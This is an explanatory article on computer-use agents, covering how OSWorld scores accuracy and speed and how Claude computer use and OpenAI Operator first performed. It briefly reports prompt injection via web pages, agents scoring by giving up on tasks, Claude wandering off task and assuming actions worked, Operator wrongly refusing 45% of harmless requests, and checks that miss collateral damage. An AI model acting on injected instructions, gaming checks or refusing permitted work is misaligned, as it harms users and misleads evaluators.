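# Computer-use agents and OSWorld-style benchmarks: accuracy, speed and early deployment

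## How an AI agent operates a screen, and what accuracy and speed mean for it

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by viewing the screen and issuing mouse and keyboard actions. Researchers also call them GUI agents, after the graphical user interface (the windows, menus and buttons) they operate. Most other automation relies on a programming interface, a set of commands that an application's developer has made available to other programs. A computer-use agent does not need one, so in principle it can work in any application that a person can. The user states the task in ordinary language, and a large language model that accepts both images and text chooses the actions.

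Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. The common reference point is OSWorld, a set of 369 desktop tasks. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported a best score of 12% for AI agents and 72% for people. By September 2026 the leading models had passed the human score, and *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) named speed and cost as a key barrier to wider use.

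### One task, step by step

An AI agent might be asked to double-space two paragraphs in LibreOffice Writer, a free word processor. The agent consists of a model and a harness, which is the ordinary software around the model. The harness captures the screen, passes images and text to the model, carries out the actions the model returns and enforces limits.

The harness first sends the model a screenshot and the instruction. The model replies in text, usually with some reasoning followed by an action, such as dragging the mouse from the start of the first paragraph to the end of the second. The harness performs the drag and captures a new screenshot, which shows both paragraphs highlighted. Over the next rounds, the model outputs clicks on the Format menu, the Paragraph entry, the line-spacing list in the dialog that opens, "Double" and OK. The last screenshot shows the lines further apart,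 and the model reports that the task is finished. Each round of observing the screen, calling the model and acting is a step, so this run takes seven steps if nothing goes wrong. A model that uses the keyboard shortcut for double spacing could finish in three.

In *Efficient GUI Agents*, Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026) write the loop as a_t ~ π(g, o_t, m_t). Here π is the agent's way of choosing the action a at step t, given the goal g, the current observation o and whatever the agent has retained of earlier steps, m. In OSWorld the actions are short lines of Python code, for example a click at a point 300 pixels across and 540 down. Xie and colleagues added the special actions WAIT, DONE and FAIL, the last for tasks that the agent judges impossible. They also set a step budget (the maximum number of steps per task) of 15, though later experiments often allowed 50 or 100.

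When the run ends, a checking script inspects the state of the computer, regardless of the steps the agent took. For the double-spacing job, it would open the document and compare the spacing of each paragraph with what the instruction required. For a computer-use agent, "accuracy" usually means the success rate, which is the share of tasks that pass this check.

### What the model receives

Designers have given models the screen in three forms. The simplest is the screenshot, which shows what a person would see and is available in every application. However, the model must then work out the exact position of what it needs to click. Turning an intention such as "click OK" into the right position on the screen is called grounding, and 2024 models were poor at it.

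An accessibility tree is a structured text description of the elements on screen, originally made for screen readers and other assistive software. Each entry lists an element's type, name, text, position and size, so the model can copy coordinates instead of estimating them. Raw trees are so large that Xie and colleagues had to filter them heavily before a model could use them, and some applications support the format badly. *OSWorld-Human* (2025), a study of how long agents take, found that building the tree took between 3 and 26 seconds, with office programs among the slowest.

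Numbered marks are a compromise. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (2023) introduced the method of drawing marks over meaningful regions of an image so that a model can refer to a region by its mark. In OSWorld's version, the harness draws a numbered box around each element in the accessibility tree, the model outputs a number, and the harness looks up that element's position. This works well for buttons but rather poorly for the first step of the double-spacing task, because a text selection starts and ends at points inside a paragraph, not at a box. Spreadsheets have so many cells that the boxes clutter the screen.

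Adding information to the screenshot does not reliably help an agent. On one LibreOffice Writer task in *OSWorld-Human*, an open-source agent called Agent S2 took 21 steps with screenshots alone, 50 (the step limit) with the accessibility tree added, and 16 with both the tree and the marks added. The ranking differed in other applications. Xie and colleagues expected screenshots alone to prevail in the long run, although these gave the weakest results overall in their own tests. Two years later, Aggarwal and colleagues gave agents only screenshots.

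### One model or several

A single model can both plan the next action and produce its coordinates, but several 2025 agents split this work between two models. A large general model, the planner, describes the next action in words, and a smaller model trained for grounding uses that description and the current screenshot to return a position. Some agents make additional model calls at every step. Agent S2 uses a model to examine the result of each action, while GTA1, another open-source agent, requests several candidate actions at once and uses a judge model to choose among them.

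Dividing the work between a planner and a grounding model had some success. *OSWorld-Human* notes that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 model scored 28% on OSWorld with 100 steps in February 2025, and that three weeks later Agent S2, built around the same model, reached 34.5% with 50 steps. The gain can't be attributed to the grounding model alone, since Agent S2 also reviewed its own actions and retrieved notes on similar tasks. Divided agents can also fail because the grounding model misses a target that the planner chose correctly. In one run, GTA1's planner asked for a click on a blue "Open" button, the grounding model missed it, and the agent repeated the attempt until it had used all 100 steps.

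### Tokens and the two parts of a model call

Language models process text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and they convert images into tokens as well. A model call has two parts. The model first reads the prompt, which holds the instruction, the current screenshot and some record of earlier steps. Engineers call this prefill, and the hardware can work on many prompt tokens at the same time. The model then generates its output one token after another, each depending on those before it, which engineers call decoding. Bai and colleagues measure the two parts by the time to the first output token and the average time for each token after it. For an output of k tokens:

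call time = time to first token + (k − 1) × time per later token

Suppose, for illustration, that a model takes 2 seconds to produce its first token and 0.02 seconds for each later one. An output of 400 tokens then takes about 10 seconds. The coordinates of a click need only a dozen or so tokens, which would take little more than 2 seconds on their own, so the model spends most of the 10 seconds writing the reasoning that precedes the click. Many models have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much reasoning they write.

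The prompt also tends to grow with each step. In many agents, the prompt for step 10 includes the screenshots and plans from steps 1 to 9, and *OSWorld-Human* found that late steps could take three times as long as early ones. Designers can cap the growth by keeping only recent screenshots. Xie and colleagues kept the last three observations, and Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, kept 20 screenshots. With a cap, however, evidence of an early mistake eventually drops out of the prompt even though the mistake is still in the document.

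### How the seconds add up

Task time is the clock time from giving the agent its instruction to its stopping. Aggarwal and colleagues leave out the time for preparing the computer beforehand and for checking the result afterwards. With average values for each part of a step, the sum is simple:

task time = number of steps × (observing + model call + action + waiting)

The formula includes waiting time because an application needs time to respond, for instance to draw the Paragraph dialog after the click that opens it. Aggarwal and colleagues put the usual time between issuing an action and receiving the next screenshot at 2 to 3 seconds. If each model call takes 10 seconds and the rest of each step takes 3, the seven-step run lasts 91 seconds.

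*OSWorld-Human* reports that an agent took 12 minutes on a double-spacing task that, by the paper's estimate, a person with introductory computer experience would finish in under 30 seconds. Those 12 minutes could be 24 steps of 30 seconds or 48 steps of 15 seconds, and the remedy would differ. A faster model shortens each step. Better decisions reduce the number of steps, and so does batching, in which the model issues several actions in one response without a new screenshot between them. When people worked through OSWorld's tasks by hand for *OSWorld-Human*, LibreOffice Writer tasks took 7.5 actions on average, but these fell into only 3.2 groups that could each be carried out from a single view of the screen.

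More reasoning makes every model call longer, but it may reduce the number of steps by preventing wrong clicks. An agent that gives up early also has a short task time, so task time means little without the success rate.

### Why small error rates matter over many steps

If a task needs n steps, and each step succeeds with probability p regardless of whether the others succeed, the chance that all of them succeed is p^n.

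| Success per step | 7 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 93% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Over 30 steps, raising the accuracy of each step from 95% to 99% more than triples the success rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that even at 99%, the chance of finishing without an error falls below one half at 69 steps. So a model can click correctly nearly every time and still fail most long tasks.

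Wang and colleagues treat the formula only as a baseline because real steps are not independent. An agent that opens the wrong menu, for example, may notice this in the next screenshot and close it. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents a desktop on which an agent had just made a mistake. Qwen3-VL-Plus, a model from Alibaba, still completed 55% of the tasks when it took over immediately, but only 34% when five more steps had followed the mistake. Agents did worse in Hu and colleagues' tests, which used tasks averaging more than 60 steps. Six models noticed an earlier error unprompted in only 20% to 38% of cases, and the two strongest, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, recovered from fewer than a quarter of the errors. Both tests started from failed runs, so they leave out many slips that agents correct immediately and probably understate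 recovery in ordinary use.

Agents may be able to recover from more errors than they usually do. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that agents seldom returned to an earlier good state unprompted. Explicitly telling a model to restore that state raised the rate of successful recovery more than tenfold.

Recovering from errors can greatly increase the share of long runs that survive. Wang and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an error-free run has a 3% chance per step of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if the agent can't recover, compared with about 60% if it has a 25% chance per step of clearing the error.

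Errors also cluster. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that a wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times likelier to be wrong, though its agents worked on programming and text-terminal tasks, not graphical screens. For a given average error rate, clustering concentrates mistakes in fewer runs, so more runs finish without errors than p^n predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) reported a success rate on chains of 20 subtasks that was 33 percentage points above the prediction for independent errors. Part of that gap arose because the grading did not require every earlier subtask to be correct, and the agents made programming-interface calls instead of operating a screen.

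Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to task length in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), measuring length by the time a person needs. If the risk of failure per minute of human work is constant, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. Ord concluded in 2026 that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that success rates across many different tasks cannot establish this. If half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and half carry 10%, the average risk at the first step is 5.5%. By step 31, most runs of the riskier tasks have failed, and the average risk among the surviving runs is about 1.5%, although the risk within each task never changed.

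### Correct, soon, and in time

Accuracy and speed are separate requirements, and how much each matters depends on the task. An agent that sorts a folder of invoices overnight can be slow if the result is right, but someone waiting at their desk for an agent to change two paragraphs will not accept 12 minutes.

Each action must also reach the screen before the screen changes in a way that makes the action wrong. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) give the example of a balloon that drifts across the display. The agent picked the correct position for the image it had received, but its click missed by 84 pixels because the balloon moved during the model call. The same problem arises with a notification that vanishes after a few seconds, or a pop-up that covers the OK button of the Paragraph dialog while the model is still generating its reply. Overall task time does not show whether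 an agent can act in time, because one badly timed click can fail in an otherwise quick run.

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an average gap of 6.51 seconds between observation and action on OSWorld. It also describes the reverse error, in which the harness captures the screen too soon after a click and the model receives a half-drawn window. The usual protection is a fixed pause after each action, which ranges from 0 to 10 seconds in OSWorld's official agent scripts. Long pauses let an agent score well on a benchmark whose screens mostly stay still, but they make tasks take longer and don't help when a target moves while the model is working.

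## OSWorld (2024): 369 desktop tasks and a best score of 12%

Before 2024, many benchmarks for computer-use agents consisted of recorded demonstrations. A person completed each task once, and the benchmark compared the agent's actions with the recording. This penalises an agent that uses a keyboard shortcut where the person opened a menu, even if the document ends up the same. The agent also cannot explore, because it can reach only the screens in the recording.

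*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaced recordings with working websites. It has 812 tasks on purpose-built versions of four common kinds of site, including an online shop and a discussion forum, filled with data from real sites. In one task, the agent must find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan a tour of them on a map and add the plan to a file in a software project. A program then checks the file, so any method that produces the right contents counts. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks.

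WebArena's tasks all take place in the browser, and its agents cannot right-click or hold down the control key to select several items. Xie and colleagues built OSWorld to cover the rest of the computer, including office programs, email, image editing, the file system and tasks that combine several of these.

### From forum questions to test tasks

Most of OSWorld's tasks came from questions and tips in forums, tutorials and how-to videos. The instructions often keep the vague wording of ordinary users. One user wants to make Bing "the main search thingy", and another has closed a panel in a presentation program and cannot get it back. Descriptions of jobs that span several applications were scarce online, so the researchers devised many of those tasks themselves. Another 84 tasks came from earlier benchmarks.

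Of the 369 tasks, 268 stay within one application and 101 need several. The applications are Chrome, the email program Thunderbird, the media player VLC, the code editor VS Code, the image editor GIMP, LibreOffice Writer (documents), Calc (spreadsheets) and Impress (slides), and basic tools such as the file manager and the terminal, where users type commands. They all run on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, because licences restrict the free distribution of Windows and macOS and because open-source programs are easier to inspect from outside. Eight tasks depend on Google Drive and often fail to start properly. Xie and colleagues allow testers to leave them out, so some later results cover 361 tasks.

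Each task runs in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. An agent that deletes the wrong folder does no lasting damage, because the harness can restore the machine from a snapshot, a saved copy of its complete state. After restoring the snapshot, the harness downloads the files the task needs and opens the right applications. Many tasks start partway through a piece of work, with a half-finished document on the screen, because that is when people tend to ask for help. The tasks have 302 different starting states.

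The agent has full use of the mouse and keyboard. It can right-click, drag and scroll anywhere on a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen, and press any combination of keys. It can also answer WAIT, for instance while a program loads, or end the run with DONE or FAIL.

The original runs limited each task to 15 steps and 30 minutes, which Xie and colleagues considered enough for most tasks. One step could include several actions, because the model could reply with several lines of Python, including loops that repeat a keystroke. Even so, the step limit was tight for the longest tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the benchmark, estimates that about 12% of the tasks take more than 20 clicks, text entries or keyboard commands. One, which involves marking multiple-choice exams and entering the scores in a spreadsheet, takes 104.

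### Deleting Amazon's cookies, from start to verdict

In one task, the user wants to browse in private and asks the agent to remove all the "tracking things" that Amazon may have saved. The agent has to work out that the user means cookies, small pieces of data that websites store in the browser to recognise returning visitors.

The agent receives the instruction and its first view of the desktop. In a sensible run, it would open Chrome's settings, find the list of data that websites have stored, search it for "amazon", delete the entries and confirm. It then issues DONE to end its part in the test.

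The checking script now retrieves Chrome's cookie data from the virtual machine and searches it for cookies that belong to the domain ".amazon.com". The agent passes if none remain. Xie and colleagues print a simplified version of the script, with one function that fetches the cookies, a rule that names the domain and a second function that applies the rule. OSWorld's documentation describes the same division across the whole benchmark, with "getters" that collect evidence from the machine and "metrics" that evaluate it.

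An agent passes whether it opens five wrong menus first or types the address of the right settings page immediately. The script also doesn't check what else happened to the computer. If the agent cleared all browsing data, it would delete every other site's cookies along with Amazon's, and the user would have to log in again everywhere. That run would still pass under the printed rule. So would a run that left cookies from Amazon's British site, which uses a different domain, although the user would probably want those deleted too.

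Xie and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. Their scripts mainly check for the result that the instruction asks for and do little to check for unnecessary damage, and they found no efficient way to detect side effects across a whole computer. An OSWorld success rate therefore measures how often agents achieved the requested result, and may include runs in which they also harmed something else.

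### 134 ways of checking

OSWorld uses 134 different checking functions for its 369 tasks, while WebArena uses five for its 812. Desktop tasks require this variety because each application stores its results differently. To check a new setting in VS Code, a script can read the program's settings file. To check a draft email that must not be sent yet, it looks up the recipient's address in the accessibility tree of the compose window. Some answers change from day to day, such as an article's citation count, so a script gets the current value from the web when it checks the task.

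Many office tasks instead rely on a reference file. In one task, the agent must update a bookkeeping sheet with recent transactions. The harness places the spreadsheet and images of the receipts on the desktop and opens the spreadsheet in Calc. After the run, the script copies the spreadsheet out of the virtual machine and compares specified ranges of cells with a finished version prepared for the benchmark. The script checks only whether the cells match, so it can't detect whether the agent read the receipts correctly or guessed a number.

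Comparing results with a reference file has some of the same problems as using recorded demonstrations. The agent can choose its own method, but its result must still resemble the one the task's author expected. A script can accept any of several reference files, but only if its author thought of the alternatives. Some scripts also give partial credit for partly correct results, so the published success rates include fractional scores for a few tasks.

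Nine authors spent about 1,800 hours over three months building the benchmark, including roughly two hours on each task's checking script. Two colleagues who had not written the task then tried to complete it, and the team corrected the problems they found. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), by XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind the benchmark, still describes about 300 problems found later.

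### Tasks that nobody can complete

Thirty of the tasks, ten of them in GIMP, are impossible by design. They come from real users' requests for features that a program had dropped or never had. The correct response is FAIL, and OSWorld's documentation lists an empty checking function for such tasks because there is nothing on the computer to inspect.

Recognising impossible requests matters in practice, because an assistant that cannot do so may waste time or change things at random. The 30 tasks that test this also reward agents for giving up. An agent that answered FAIL to every instruction without looking at the screen would score 30 out of 369, or 8.1%, which is higher than 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input that Xie and colleagues tested.

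Some agents gave up easily, as Xie and colleagues noticed in Google's Gemini Pro when it worked from screenshots alone. It scored 5.80%, the highest of any agent that used only screenshots, and passed 6 of the 26 GIMP tasks. The correct response to ten of those 26 tasks is FAIL, so part of its lead probably came from giving up easily.

The wording of the prompt has a large effect on how often a model judges a task impossible. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 that some WebArena tasks might be impossible, it wrongly rejected 54.9% of the feasible ones. Removing the hint raised its total score from 11.70% to 14.41%, but it then recognised fewer of the impossible tasks. OSWorld's prompt included a FAIL option but instructed models not to use it lightly.

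### The human baseline

University computer science students attempted all 369 tasks to provide a human baseline. They had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks or used the software before. They completed 267 tasks correctly (72.36%). The median time was 111.94 seconds, and a considerable number of tasks took 15 minutes or more.

Xie and colleagues also tested people on 100 WebArena tasks under the same conditions. People completed about 88% of these tasks, with a median time of 35.38 seconds. On OSWorld, they took roughly three times as long and failed more than twice as often. The paper concludes that desktop tasks demand more skill than purely web-based ones.

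The comparison is inexact. In their own study, Zhou and colleagues had five graduate students attempt 170 WebArena tasks, and measured 78.24% accuracy and an average time of 110 seconds. An average is usually higher than a median when a few tasks take very long, which may explain much of the difference in time but does not explain the ten-point difference in accuracy. The choice of people and tasks can evidently change a human baseline by that much on the same benchmark, so a model that scores within a few points of 72% on OSWorld has not clearly done better or worse than people.

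The students who scored 72.36% were not experts in these applications. They had to look for GIMP's brightness control, for example, which someone who edits images every day would know how to find. Epoch AI suspects that many of the longest times come from people learning an unfamiliar program. The students' success rate varied by application, from 80.85% in Impress and 78.26% in Chrome to 61.70% in Calc and 46.67% in Thunderbird, which had only 15 tasks.

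People's success rate also fell with the time they took, from 84.91% on tasks that took them under a minute to 81.08% on those that took one to three minutes and 49.57% on those that took longer. This doesn't prove that long tasks are hard for people, because OSWorld sorted the tasks by how long people needed, so a simple task on which a student got stuck ended up in the slowest group.

An agent could score above the human baseline. Xie and colleagues did not analyse why people failed 102 of the 369 tasks, but Epoch AI assumes a mixture of ambiguous instructions, low motivation and faulty tasks. On WebArena, Zhou and colleagues found that half of the human failures came from misreading the request (for example, reporting the travel distance instead of the travel time), giving an incomplete answer or leaving the job unfinished. A careful agent could avoid such mistakes and beat the human score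 without being better at operating software. However, a faulty script rejects correct work no matter who did it, so the highest achievable score is somewhere below 100%.

### What the models of 2024 achieved

OSWorld tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, and three open models, with up to four kinds of input each. Total scores ranged from 0.99% to 12.24%, and the open models all scored below 3%. The table shows the best total for each kind of input and that agent's results by application group.

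| Input | Model | All tasks | Operating system | LibreOffice | Chrome, VLC, Thunderbird | VS Code, GIMP | Several applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | GPT-4 | 12.2% | 20.8% | 3.6% | 25.6% | 26.5% | 3.0% |
| Screenshot | Gemini Pro Vision | 5.8% | 8.3% | 3.6% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 2.1% |
| Screenshot and tree | GPT-4V | 12.2% | 16.7% | 7.0% | 24.5% | 18.4% | 4.6% |
| Screenshot with numbered marks | GPT-4V | 11.8% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 22.8% | 14.3% | 6.6% |
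| People | – | 72.4% | 75.0% | 71.8% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 73.3% |

GPT-4 got the highest score, about 45 of the 369 tasks, using only the accessibility tree and no screenshots. GPT-4V, the version that accepts images, scored 5.26% with screenshots alone and 12.17% with both screenshots and the tree. But adding the tree lowered Gemini Pro Vision's score from 5.80% to 3.48%.

Agents did comparatively well where they could type commands instead of clicking. GPT-4o, given both screenshots and the accessibility tree, passed 10 of the 24 operating-system tasks, many of which a terminal command can solve. Agents did poorly on spreadsheets. All six that relied on screenshots failed all 47 Calc tasks, and so did GPT-4 with the accessibility tree, even though it had the highest overall score. The best agent on Calc passed four tasks.

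People's results differed by less than five percentage points between the groups in the table. Xie and colleagues take this contrast with the models as a sign that people and models approach computer tasks differently. Results are less uniform in single applications. On the 15 Thunderbird tasks, for example, GPT-4V with numbered marks passed five and people passed seven.

Tasks that span several applications were among the hardest for agents. OSWorld gives 6.57% as the best success rate on these tasks, achieved by GPT-4V with numbered marks, although its detailed results also include 7.56% for GPT-4o with the accessibility tree. Even the best agent therefore failed more than nine in ten of the tasks that most resemble office work, such as extracting charts from an emailed document and uploading them to an online folder.

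### Why the agents failed

Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed runs by GPT-4V agents and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. The comments in the model's code often described a sensible plan, but the coordinates were wrong. An agent that missed a button often clicked again in nearly the same place until it ran out of steps. Other stray clicks opened menus, pop-ups or unrelated programs, and the agent could not get back to its task. On Nike's website, one agent clicked the "favourite" button instead of a product category and never recovered.

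Unexpected windows also caused trouble when the agent had made no mistake. Many web pages open with a request to accept cookies, which blocks the rest of the page until the visitor responds. Agents tried clicking on the page underneath, which had no effect.

The OSWorld paper also lists a lack of software knowledge as a cause of failure, but its example looks more like a grounding failure. The agent had to darken an image in GIMP, and the paper reports that it did not know which menu to use. However, the agent's code correctly named the "Colors" menu and its "Brightness-Contrast" entry. It estimated the entry's position by assuming that the lines of the menu were 28 pixels apart, and it opened and cancelled four wrong dialogs in turn, for shadows, exposure, colour balance and colour temperature.

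Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus showed a similar gap between planning and execution. Its general approach was often sound, but it mistook column B of a spreadsheet for column C and treated a double-click as a way to select a file rather than open it. It scored between 2.42% and 6.72%, depending on the input.

More accurate clicking alone would not have brought agents close to the human score. GPT-4 failed almost 88% of the tasks even when it could copy on-screen positions from the accessibility tree. Some of these failures came from misread instructions. In one run, the user asked the agent to cut a section out of a video with GIMP, but the agent did this with a terminal command instead.

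### Resolution, history and moved windows

OSWorld also reports how screenshot resolution affected the scores. With screenshots alone, GPT-4V did better at higher resolution. This is plausible, since a small button may be illegible in a reduced image, and the model still had to give coordinates for the full-size screen. When the screenshots had numbered marks and the model only had to name a number, reducing them to 768 by 432 pixels improved the results, and only a further reduction clearly harmed them.

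A longer record of earlier steps helped when it included text from the accessibility tree. It made no difference when it consisted of screenshots, and Xie and colleagues infer that the models of the time were poor at extracting information from a series of images. Both experiments used only a tenth of the tasks, so one extra success would raise the score by almost three percentage points, and the direction of the results is more reliable than their exact size.

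A third experiment shows that even the successes were fragile. It used 28 tasks on which GPT-4V with numbered marks did well, with a success rate of 50.79%. Before the agent began, the experiment moved the application's window, shrank it or covered the screen with unrelated programs. Success fell to between 15% and 37%, depending on the change. The agent could sometimes switch to the right window, but it did not enlarge a small one. A person would hardly notice such differences, which are normal on a real desktop.

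It is also uncertain how well the results carry over to other operating systems. Xie and colleagues adapted 43 tasks to Windows and tested GPT-4V on both systems, using screenshots alone. It scored 4.88% on Ubuntu and 2.55% on Windows, with a correlation of 0.7 between the two sets of results. They conclude that findings from OSWorld transfer to Windows with high reliability, but the scores correspond to only about two successes on Ubuntu and one on Windows, which is weak evidence for that conclusion.

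### No credit for speed

Speed affects an OSWorld score only when a run exceeds its limits. An agent that completes a task in two minutes gets the same score as one that takes 29. The 30-minute limit is about 16 times the median time people needed, and it allows an average of two minutes per step in a 15-step run. Xie and colleagues mention that slow responses sometimes caused a run to exceed its limits.

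The study timed the human participants but reported only success rates and step counts for the agents. Readers in 2024 therefore could not tell whether the best agent, which completed 12% of the tasks, was fast enough to be useful.

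## Claude computer use and OpenAI Operator: the first products, 2024–2025

Six months after OSWorld appeared, Anthropic let outside developers try a computer-use agent. In January 2025 OpenAI began offering its own, Operator, to ordinary subscribers. Both companies reported OSWorld scores above the 12% reported in the original study. Neither published task times, so the first evidence on speed came from journalists and, in May 2025, from a benchmark called OSUniverse.

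### Anthropic's beta for developers

Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced the feature on 22 October 2024 as a public beta for developers, with no finished application for consumers. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (2024) that developers had to supply the computer themselves. Anthropic's demonstration used a virtual Linux desktop. In *Computer Using AI is Solved* (2026), Furze remembers the desktop as limited to a few applications and a restricted browser.

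Inaccurate clicks had been the most common fault in the failed OSWorld runs of early 2024, and Anthropic's training targeted them. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, Claude learned to count how many pixels the cursor had to move to reach its target. The training used only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, but the skill carried over quickly to other software.

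With screenshots alone and OSWorld's standard budget of 15 steps, Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks, compared with 7.8% for the next-best system of that kind. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* also reports 22% with up to 50 steps, but Anthropic improved the prompt for that test too, so the gain may not come from the extra steps alone. Success on office tasks rose from 7.7% to 17.9%, while success on operating-system tasks fell from 54.2% to 41.7%. OSWorld has only 24 operating-system tasks, so the fall amounts to three tasks and could be chance. Claude still failed almost nine in ten tasks that span several applications.

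Anthropic described computer use as "slow and often error-prone". Claude had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming, and it could miss a notification that appeared between two screenshots. While Anthropic was recording one of its launch demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. In another demonstration, it abandoned a coding task and looked at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

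Anthropic advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks, run the agent in a separate virtual machine and involve a person in sensitive tasks. One reason was prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions on a web page and the model follows them. It also steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites, partly because of the approaching US elections.

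Computer use was still in beta after the release of the Claude 4 models in 2025. Anthropic warned in its developer documentation from that period, *Computer use*, that the agent might be too slow compared with a person. It recommended uses where speed is not critical, such as gathering background information and testing software. It also warned that Claude sometimes assumes an action has worked, and suggested a prompt that makes it take and evaluate a screenshot after each step. These checks should catch some errors but also make runs longer.

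### Operator and its OSWorld score

Google was developing its own browser agent, Project Mariner. ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* mentions only a limited release of agents with Google's Gemini 2.0 models at the end of 2024.

OpenAI launched Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview, an early version that had known limitations and would change in response to feedback (OpenAI, *Introducing Operator*, 2025). Only US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month, could use it. They typed a request and could watch the agent work in a remote browser. Its model, Computer-Using Agent, combined GPT-4o's image understanding with reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts.

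OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports a 38.1% success rate on OSWorld. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) gives a default limit of 200 steps, with one attempt per task.

The two companies' results are hard to compare because their agents had different step limits. Claude scored 14.9% with 15 steps, and three months later OpenAI's agent scored 38.1% with up to 200. Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent*, a review by the journalist Casey Newton, treats this rise as a sign of rapid progress. OpenAI instead compared its score with Claude's 22%, which is fairer, though its agent was still allowed four times as many steps. OpenAI found that its score rose as it allowed more steps, but at 10 seconds each, 200 steps would take more than half an hour.

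The test also differed from the product. Operator worked only in a browser, while OSWorld covers a whole desktop. In its OSWorld prompt, OpenAI told the agent that nobody would be watching and that it should not ask for confirmation, whereas Operator was supposed to ask users to approve every significant action.

OpenAI gave a better idea of everyday use by trying a handful of requests ten times each. The agent created a shopping list in the to-do program Todoist and a playlist of 1990s songs in Spotify every time. It found a suitable house in Seattle on the property site Redfin only three times, and formatted a short text in an unfamiliar web editor four times. It found a London concert hall that met the user's conditions in three of ten attempts, but in eight of ten with a more detailed prompt that gave exact hours and suggested looking at the site's filters. Ten attempts is a small sample,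 and a user who already knows where to find the filters has less need of an agent.

OpenAI wrote little about Operator's speed at launch, noting only that the agent went through much trial and error and acted inefficiently on unfamiliar interfaces. It also acknowledged that the agent had difficulty with slideshows and calendars.

### Errors and safeguards in Operator

Before releasing Operator, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 requests of the kind it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong person, a wrong food order and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The 13 errors don't give the model's overall failure rate, because an agent can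 also fail without doing harm.

Copying text was another weakness. OpenAI asked the agent to find the genetic sequence of an Ebola virus in an online archive and report its first 60 letters. It reached the right page in all ten attempts but never reported the letters correctly. The agent almost always read complicated strings from the screenshot, although it could have copied and pasted them.

OpenAI relied on four main restrictions to limit the damage from such mistakes:

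- Operator asked the user to take over the browser for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors.
- It was supposed to ask for confirmation before any significant action, such as placing an order or sending an email.
- On sensitive sites, such as email services, it paused if the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI called this watch mode.
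- It refused some tasks outright, including bank transfers and decisions on job applications.

OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. In a test with 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it. The safeguards took up users' time and attention. Operator also wrongly refused 45% of the harmless requests in a test set developed for ChatGPT, compared with 10% for GPT-4o.

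In May 2025, OpenAI replaced Operator's model with one based on o3, a model trained to reason at length. In July it merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which could also run programs, read web pages as text and write research reports. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, the new product was open to Plus and Team subscribers as well as Pro. It kept Operator's confirmations and watch mode. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases that required it, including every case that involved completing a financial transaction.

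### What reviewers saw

OpenAI's launch demonstrations included buying groceries and concert tickets. The Axios article *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) pointed out that these tasks were already easy without an agent.

Newton tried Operator on the afternoon of its release and noted how long several tasks took. Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post used it for a week for a review that the NZ Herald reprinted. In *ChatGPT Agent*, Lee (2025) gave Operator and its successor the same grocery list. The table shows the tasks for which these reviewers reported times.

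| Task | Review | Time | Result and help needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List walking tours in London | Platformer | About 1 minute | Completed without help |
| Write a lesson plan on *The Great Gatsby* | Platformer | About 8 minutes | Completed, but the free version of ChatGPT did equally well in less time |
| Put three items in an online grocery cart | Platformer | 15 minutes | Searched in the wrong city; Newton took over to log in and choose the shop |
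| Check the price of an Uber to the airport | Platformer | 5 minutes | Newton supplied an email address, a phone number and a code |
| Find a cheaper internet plan | NZ Herald | About 2 minutes after login | Misread the price, then corrected it when asked for the full cost |
| Order 16 groceries (ChatGPT agent) | Lee | Gave up after 6 minutes | Found 15 items but could not log in until Lee intervened |

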